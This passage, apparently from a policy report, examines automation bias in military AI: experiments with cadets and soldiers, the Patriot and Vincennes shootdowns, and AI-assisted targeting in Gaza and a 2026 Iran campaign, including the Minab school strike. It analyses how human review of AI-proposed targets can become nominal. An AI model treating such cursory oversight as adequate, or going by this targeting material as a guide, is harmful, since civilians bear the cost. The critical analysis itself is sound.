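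The groups also differed in ways unrelated to military training. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public sample. About 59% of cadets had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the public. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

The groups also answered three years apart, all the civilians in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the year from that of being a cadet. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much, because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and most people's understanding of AI is still basic. The argument is fair for the aircraft task but less convincing for an adviser called an "AI algorithm". By 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes, which might have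 made them warier of AI or more comfortable with it.

The gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and the index of AI background. This makes it less likely that any of these explains the whole difference. But the practice score, which is out of five, is a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for it removes only part of skill's effect.

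The regression also gives little evidence that learning about AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the public on the index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but after controlling for group, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. Something else, such as the cadets' skill or confidence at the task, may have mattered more.

Cadets were generally less willing than the public to change their minds, whoever was advising them. The paper's text gives switching rates of 6.5% of rounds for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%. In both cases, cadets switched a little over half as often. The advice was right only about half the time, and a participant who ignored all of it would have scored as having no automation bias, but would do badly with a classifier that is right 399 times in 400.

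One result suggests that cadets weighed the advice. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6% when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. In the public sample, neither factor made a significant difference. The cadets responded to the information about testing as people with calibrated trust should, but the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no better than the other. The experiment gave the cadets only a description of each adviser and no chance to learn how reliable it really was.

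The test was also much easier on participants than military work would be. It took a median of 12 minutes, while the complacency that Parasuraman's group observed took about 20 minutes to appear. Cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing and faced no penalty for wrong answers. Defense One (2026) reported that the researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle would make military personnel more likely to trust a faulty system. The ten-second limit creates some time pressure, but it doesn't reproduce fatigue or fear.

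Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect omission errors. Participants had to classify every aircraft, so they could not overlook one as an operator might overlook the launcher in the orchard that the detector never marks. They also caution that an army's procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than they should. An officer who follows them may make the same mistakes as one with automation bias, and a test of individual cadets would not reveal this problem.

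### Israeli soldiers and strike recommendations

The experiments closest to the analyst's work are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

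Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have too readily assumed that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. His results give good reason to doubt that soldiers always do. They also suggest that soldiers consider the stakes, since the soldiers were more reluctant to use the software's information as the expected harm increased.

However, officers can prefer human advice and still rely too much on software. Suppose they approve 70 of 100 strikes proposed by people and 60 of 100 proposed by software, when only 50 in each group are justified. They trust the software less than they trust people, but still approve at least ten unjustified strikes on its recommendation. A lower approval rate for software counts as algorithm aversion only if following more of its recommendations would have led to better decisions. If human intelligence officers were more accurate, the participants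 were right to prefer them.

The effect of the additional information is also hard to judge without knowing which strikes participants should have approved. The researchers say the information encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but in the experiment described earlier, a richer display made people accept more advice whether it was right or wrong. An army that adopted explanations because they raised approval rates could approve more bad strikes as well as more good ones.

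Participants' attitudes may also matter. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, summarised the results as showing higher approval among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. If that summary is accurate, two officers could see the same evidence and reach different decisions for reasons that better software would not remove.

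Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations and calls for research on when reliance rises and falls. Experience with the system is one condition to test, since soldiers who are wary of unfamiliar software in an experiment might become less wary once it has worked well for them.

### Australian cadets and a machine's labels

Officer cadets in Australia seem to have mostly disregarded AI decision support. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 cadets in 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon protecting fellow soldiers, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached. The cadets could fire by clicking a mouse, but were ordered to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent.

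The stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and the researchers made some of the labels incorrect. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw over the labels. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. If so, the warning could have prevented commission errors but also kept those cadets from benefiting from correct labels.

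The cadets made enough mistakes that correct labels could have improved their decisions considerably. In one set of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. If the researchers' estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that cadets made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera, even in the sharper footage.

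The study may have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. For the same footage, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the data were also consistent with correct labels lowering a 50% chance of a right decision to 40% or raising it to 60%.

The gunner also had a direct view of the scene, with the label as an addition. The analyst has only a cropped still, so she has less evidence of her own to weigh against the label. The Australian result is therefore only weak evidence that she would ignore the label.

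### What officers say they would trust

More senior officers have also expressed caution about AI in surveys. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Many had decades of service, and the military draws its generals and admirals from officers like these. Each officer read descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, who regulated it, and how many civilians died. The officers then rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

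Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, when the technology caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust, but adoption of the same technology by China or Russia had no clear effect.

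Some officers explained their ratings. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Another would never fully trust AI, but accepted that it was a big part of the future. Lushenko concludes that the results contradict earlier claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

These studies show that officers have demanding and fairly consistent preferences, but not whether those officers would check a machine's advice. Students in Skitka's experiment underestimated the accuracy of their automated aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. In the West Point study, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. An officer could sincerely tell a researcher that people must make the final decision and still accept 40 entries in ten minutes.

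The descriptions given to Lushenko's officers also included information that an analyst would lack: how precise the system was, how many soldiers it had saved and how many civilians had died. It is easy to distrust a system that has just killed many civilians, but the analyst has to decide whether to trust the classifier before the strike.

The survey's scenario describes forces using a new technology in a war, although the article presents its findings as evidence about strategic decisions, such as how leaders respond to a crisis. Lushenko's summary for Brookings, *Trust but verify*, describes the subject as service members' willingness to work with AI "on the battlefield". He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of command, which is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

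Other surveys find similar caution. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of American cadets by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, which found both trust in AI and conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Lushenko also cites a 2025 study of senior British officers, whose attitudes depended on largely the same factors as those of his American sample.

There is much less evidence about language models, which can draft plans and summarise intelligence. Unlike a cadet with an aircraft on the screen, a staff officer using one may have to judge a long summary without reading the reports behind it. The summary may leave something out even if everything in it is true. None of the experiments above tested this. Perry's *Trust but Verify*, a paper from a U.S. Air Force fellowship programme, proposes scoring language models for military decision support on character, competence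 and control. Such scores could help an army choose a model, but they would not measure how often its staff notice the model's errors.

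## What do past air-defence accidents show?

Accidents in war involve real danger, long watches and machines that have usually worked, which the experiments could not recreate. But they are rare, and investigators study them knowing how they ended. Air defence offers useful cases because its crews have worked since the 1980s with weapons that can attack on their own. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after their crews went along with a system that was wrong. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner when its crew acted on a belief that the ship's own data contradicted.

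### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system that combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He points out that Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace, where it can more easily mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

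That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to rely on automatic mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble and argued the point with the people who developed the system and its training, but "got nowhere".

### The Tornado

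In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot radar picked it up at the start of its descent. Patriot's software classifies missiles by flight path and other features. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them.

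The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and it killed both airmen.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although an aircraft whose IFF had no power might not have answered that query either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring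 battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The Army had trained its crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised against generic threats rather than those Iraq had, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

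Accounts differ on whether Patriot was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The ministry said that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a person in the loop. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues likewise write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. But Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's use of automatic mode. If the ministry and Kahn's group are right, a requirement for human approval was in force that night and did not prevent the Tornado shootdown.

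### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the Patriot system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could still select a target, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April a Patriot system falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under his command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The Register (2004) reported that two missiles hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 as he was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing him.

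While the launchers were on standby, no missile would launch unless somebody acted. The officer's order to ready them didn't mention firing, but it meant that a missile would launch unless somebody stopped it. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. To give the order safely, he had to keep track of his own batteries' settings as well as the supposed incoming missile.

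An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a short summary of its classified report. The board judged the missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths.

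Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But Patriot fired at only 11 objects in all, so nearly one in five of its targets was a friendly aircraft. When real enemies are rare enough, a classifier can be right about almost everything in the sky and still be wrong about a large share of what it marks for attack. A crew who knew only that the system was nearly always right would not have known how much to doubt a missile symbol.

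The Board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as many training exercises had already shown. The air-defence systems did not share a reliable common picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but not conditions in which many friendly aircraft were flying. The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. It acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

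Hawley was harsher, writing that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to supervise it, and had not accepted that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. The general in charge at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air-defence school, described the supervisory job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had an interest in showing that his 1992 warnings were sound, but the British inquiry and the Board both reported that crews had learned to trust the system, so the finding does not depend on him.

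### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers, displays and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The flight was 27 minutes late. It climbed normally inside its air corridor until two missiles from the Vincennes hit it, seven minutes after take-off. All 290 people aboard died.

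The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. As the aircraft left the coast, an operator designated it "unknown – assumed enemy". The sailor in charge of identification then queried its IFF, but he had to move the area his equipment was listening to by hand, and he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. He picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced a possible F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying the signal to the ship.

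The main Aegis computer never linked that code to the airliner and recorded only a type of reply that both civilian and military aircraft give. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio but got no reply. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency, and noted that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

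Rogers had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer who relayed information on air contacts began reporting that it was descending. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The tapes show the airliner was at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing at launch.

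Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. In that sense the accident is the reverse of the Patriot cases. But it is not a clear example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave no advice for the crew to reject. The mistaken "F-14" identification began with an instrument reading, which the operator matched to the wrong aircraft. The adviser then relied too much on colleagues. He testified that he had worked with them, had found them reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

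### What the screens showed

The Aegis system had the airliner's correct altitude, but its displays made it easy to miss. Captain Rogers and his senior officers watched four large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. The screens could show labels typed in by the crew, and somebody had labelled the airliner "F-14". The altitude, which could have made the crew question that label, appeared on small readouts at individual consoles. Rogers did not normally use his readout, and his large screen was set to show the gunboats.

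The tapes preserved the computer's data and many operators' actions, but investigators could not recover the console actions of the officers at the centre of the decision, who were Rogers, his air adviser and the officer directing the ship's tactics. "Aegis showed the aircraft climbing" is accurate for the system as a whole, and for the petty officer's readout if it was working properly, but the tapes cannot establish whether those three officers had the aircraft's altitude on their screens.

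The inquiry gave more than one explanation for the reported descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a man convinced that an F-14 was attacking may have unconsciously distorted the data to match. Fogarty also thought it entirely possible that the petty officer had read out the distance, which was falling, and others had heard it as altitude, or that he had confused the two himself. A plain "ascending" next to the aircraft's symbol could have prevented a mix-up between distance and altitude, but even a clear number on the screen might not have been enough if he was unconsciously distorting the data.

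Crew members' inaccurate memories made the evidence harder to interpret. One operator recalled the aircraft descending from 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away to 7,800 feet at 10 miles, but the recorded altitudes show that it was climbing, from 8,400 to about 12,950 feet. Fogarty traced another sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to a moment 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling towards the sea. Part of what the crew remembered as an attack may therefore have been the aircraft falling after their missile hit it.

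Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided Rogers's action, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had other reasons for suspicion. Both officers were guessing what Rogers would have done without the report.

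Crowe and Fogarty also found that Aegis had performed as designed, but both wanted the design changed. Fogarty recommended letting the large screens show altitude and finding a way for the IFF query to follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted vital data separated from other data. These recommendations are consistent with the finding, because a system can meet its specification and still present information badly for the decision at hand.

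A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 miles away. Its crew saw the same aircraft climbing, and some said it was an airliner. Its captain judged that it was not a threat. But the Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so comparing the two crews can't show which difference between them mattered.

### Does the Army–Navy comparison hold up?

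Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, compare the two systems to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. Both systems track aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Most automatic mode | Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person halts it | The same |
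| Doctrine | Automatic engagement is the default, in 2002 guidance | Prefers decisions by the crew |
| Identifying a contact | Operators tend to accept the system's classification | Several qualified sailors take part, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills that encourage trust in the system | Warns sailors that equipment such as IFF can fail |
| Accident | Crews went along with a false classification | Crew acted against correct altitude data |

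They conclude that neither approach removes the risk, which is hard to dispute, and that doctrine and training strongly shape how people use similar machines. The claim about doctrine and training needs better evidence than three shootdowns, which differed in much more than doctrine. The shootdowns span 15 years. The Vincennes was in a gun battle, while the battery that shot down the Tornado had only an indirect radio link to its headquarters. The comparison also covers only accidents, so it can't show how often each approach led crews to hold fire correctly.

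Part of the evidence on Navy training comes from a manual dated 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down. The Navy may have written some of the manual's scepticism in response to that incident. In the same manual, it told sailors that if time was short and no correct IFF answer came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors following that advice would treat a silent aircraft in much the same way as Patriot crews following theirs.

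The official investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' further claim that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian. Crowe stressed that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. The crew therefore ignored a correct altitude, but they had no correct identification to overrule. A fully automatic Aegis might also have fired at the airliner, since it was an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching.

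Patriot's own history is better evidence that an organisation can change how people use a machine, because the service and the basic weapon stayed the same. The Army told crews in 1984 to avoid automatic mode and later made it the default, though by then the system had also been upgraded to counter ballistic missiles.

### What more time would have changed

The inquiries agree that the crews had very little time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. More time would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software was about to correct itself. On the Vincennes, Rogers had known of a possible threat for three or four minutes, but Crist estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide. Rogers let the aircraft come from 20 miles to about 10, which gave him roughly another minute and a half, but in that time he received a false report. The delay could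 have helped only if somebody had used it to check a readout.

In both cases the crew also needed a reason not to fire. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to link the aircraft to the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that the proof never came. The Tornado likewise had to identify itself to be safe, and could not. This default is understandable for people who may have seconds to live. A year before Rogers fired, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark in the same waters. But the default endangers anyone whose radio or IFF has failed. None of the inquiries tried to estimate how many ships or batteries would have been lost if crews had been more cautious about firing.

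### What later writers added

Press reports often went further than the inquiries. The British summary listed "autonomous" operation among the causes of the Tornado's loss, using the word to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) mentioned the missing communications equipment but wrote that the system was "operating in autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that it had fired by itself. The Register quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops", but the inquiry found that the crew was fully trained and criticised the content of the training. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board thought Patriot had "too much autonomy". The Board's public summary supports the general point in more cautious terms, calling the protocol a poor match for that war and asking for more operator control.

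*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the causes to the years before either system saw combat. It argues that military software is prone to accidents when contractors settle its design early and users can comment only near the end of development, when a bad interface is expensive to change. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

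The inquiries did not test this theory, though some of their findings fit it. Engineers had programmed the broad criteria for identifying missiles before the Tornado took off, and designers had left altitude off the large Aegis screens before the Vincennes reached the Gulf. It is harder to show that earlier advice from crews would have changed these choices, since sailors preparing for war on the open ocean might not have asked for a quick way to recognise a climbing airliner.

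The theory is more convincing about a Patriot failure in 1991, when a battery did not intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had run for so long without a restart that a timing error made its tracking of incoming missiles imprecise. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long.

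## What happens to human review when AI proposes thousands of targets?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the captain of the Vincennes believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. An army that plans to bomb a building usually has much longer to check its target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers this duty part of customary law, which binds every state.

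"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a platoon under fire may check less than a planning staff with a month to prepare. The duty is less clear when attackers create the time pressure themselves. A commander who decides to strike 1,000 buildings on the first day of a war leaves his staff a few minutes to check each, though he could strike 300 that day and the rest later. If he could excuse the missing checks by arguing that nothing more was feasible at that pace, an army could reduce its legal duty by buying faster software. It seems more sensible to consider the choice of pace when judging what was feasible. The need for surprise can justify hitting many targets at once, since an enemy will move his launchers after the first bomb, but it is a weaker reason to rush the checks on a building that has stood there for years.

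*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, by the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025), examines where AI enters this process. As in the strike on the drilling rig, such software can shape the list, the summary and the harm estimate before anyone verifies the target.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. The officers alleged that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred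 names, found about one in ten wrong, and used the system anyway.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently.

Both sides agree that the software combines intelligence about people and that an analyst then makes a decision, but they disagree about how much review that decision involved. No outside body has published an audit of the strike records, so the 20 seconds and the one-in-ten error rate still rest on anonymous testimony. The Gospel's existence is better established, because the Israeli military described it publicly in 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly.

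If the checks took only 20 seconds each, as alleged, the length of the list does not fully explain why they were so short. At that speed, one analyst could check 37,000 names in about 17 twelve-hour shifts. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working the same shifts would need about a month. People who can interpret such intelligence are scarce in wartime, but finding 100 doesn't look impossible for a large army. The short checks would then reflect how much certainty commanders wanted, as well as how fast the software worked.

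Later reporting also pointed to commanders' choices. The New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (December 2024) reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. Such an order would raise the death toll even if the software never misidentified anyone. An analyst could correctly confirm that a man is a fighter, correctly count 18 relatives in his building, and approve the strike because the count is under the limit.

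### What Maven does and where people approve

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had helped American forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". He said the systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

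Maven, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts intelligence from many sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version used by Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone images with a yellow box. When a user picks one, the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. During the Iran campaign, Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude. A language model in Maven can answer questions, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

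People therefore act at two points in the program, when they validate the software's label and when they order the strike. The command's lawyers and senior officers may also review the target, as with the drilling rig. Stanley said in March that the work used to take "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. That process was slow and must have introduced its own mistakes, but it also gave several people a reason to look at each target, and some of them may have noticed things that were not their job to check.

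"Days into seconds" probably describes single steps, such as finding an object or matching a weapon to it. In the same statement, Stanley says the time needed to synchronise targeting fell "from weeks to hours". In a March post quoted by CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, also wrote that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions". Neither man said how long a person spends looking at a target.

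Sources also disagree about how many of the targets AI proposed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people had compiled the American list of fixed targets over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unidentified or moving ones. Both could be partly right, since software can rank targets that people have already identified.

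Congress has not had a clear view either. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person approved every strike, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he added. His Republican colleague Rob Wittman said a human is always in the loop.

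### How many minutes per target?

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran or how long they took, so any figure for review time depends on assumptions. The average review time per target is the number of reviewers times the hours each spends checking, divided by the number of targets.

Kane and Chaudhry give about 1,000 targets on the first day and 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of 342 a day. They also cite a claim that Maven can now support 5,000 in a single day. In exercises held by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

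The first row of the table assumes 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts who spend half their time checking 1,000 targets in one day. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Staff time to check each target |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 minutes |
| 342 targets a day | 21 minutes |
| 5,000 targets a day | 1.4 minutes |
| 8-hour shifts | 5 minutes |
| Reviewers spend 90% of their time checking | 13 minutes |
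| 2,000 reviewers | 12 hours |
| Reviewers spread the checks over the previous 30 days | 3.6 hours |

These are totals for the whole staff. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each look at a target in turn within seven minutes, they have less than two and a half minutes apiece. If the staff also examine one rejected candidate for every target struck, that time is halved.

The number of reviewers matters most because the plausible range runs from 20 to 2,000. The true figure for Iran could be anywhere in that range, or higher. Stanley says Maven has more than 50,000 users, but most of them probably do not review targets. Trained people may also be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017 (The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of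 targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report).

The next largest factor is when staff check the targets. They can check a barracks weeks ahead, but for a mobile launcher that appears at noon they have only the minutes available that day. Washington chose when to start this war, so even a small team could have spent hours on each of most of the first day's fixed targets. The first day's pace also seems to have been exceptional. Stanley said in a sworn declaration, reported by Task & Purpose, that American forces had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If those were the first 96 hours, the pace fell to roughly 330 targets a day after day one.

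### The school in Minab

One of the fixed targets on the first day was a Revolutionary Guard compound in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The compound contained the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, which the strike destroyed during the school day. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

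The school's building was once part of the base, but the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post (2026) show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Just Security cites fragments consistent with Tomahawk parts and video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval facility that day. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Several news outlets have reported that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

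*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Associated Press reported in July that investigators had done much of the work and that Central Command was reviewing it. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

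Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts largely agree. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

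Someone could still have caught the mistake just before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the platform for developing targets carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". Doctrine provides for independent vetting but makes it optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it.

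Other protections had weakened. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had improved their targeting in recent years, for example by using several intelligence sources and teams that advise on nearby civilians. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took office, he cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told the Associated Press that the cut stopped the center from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike.

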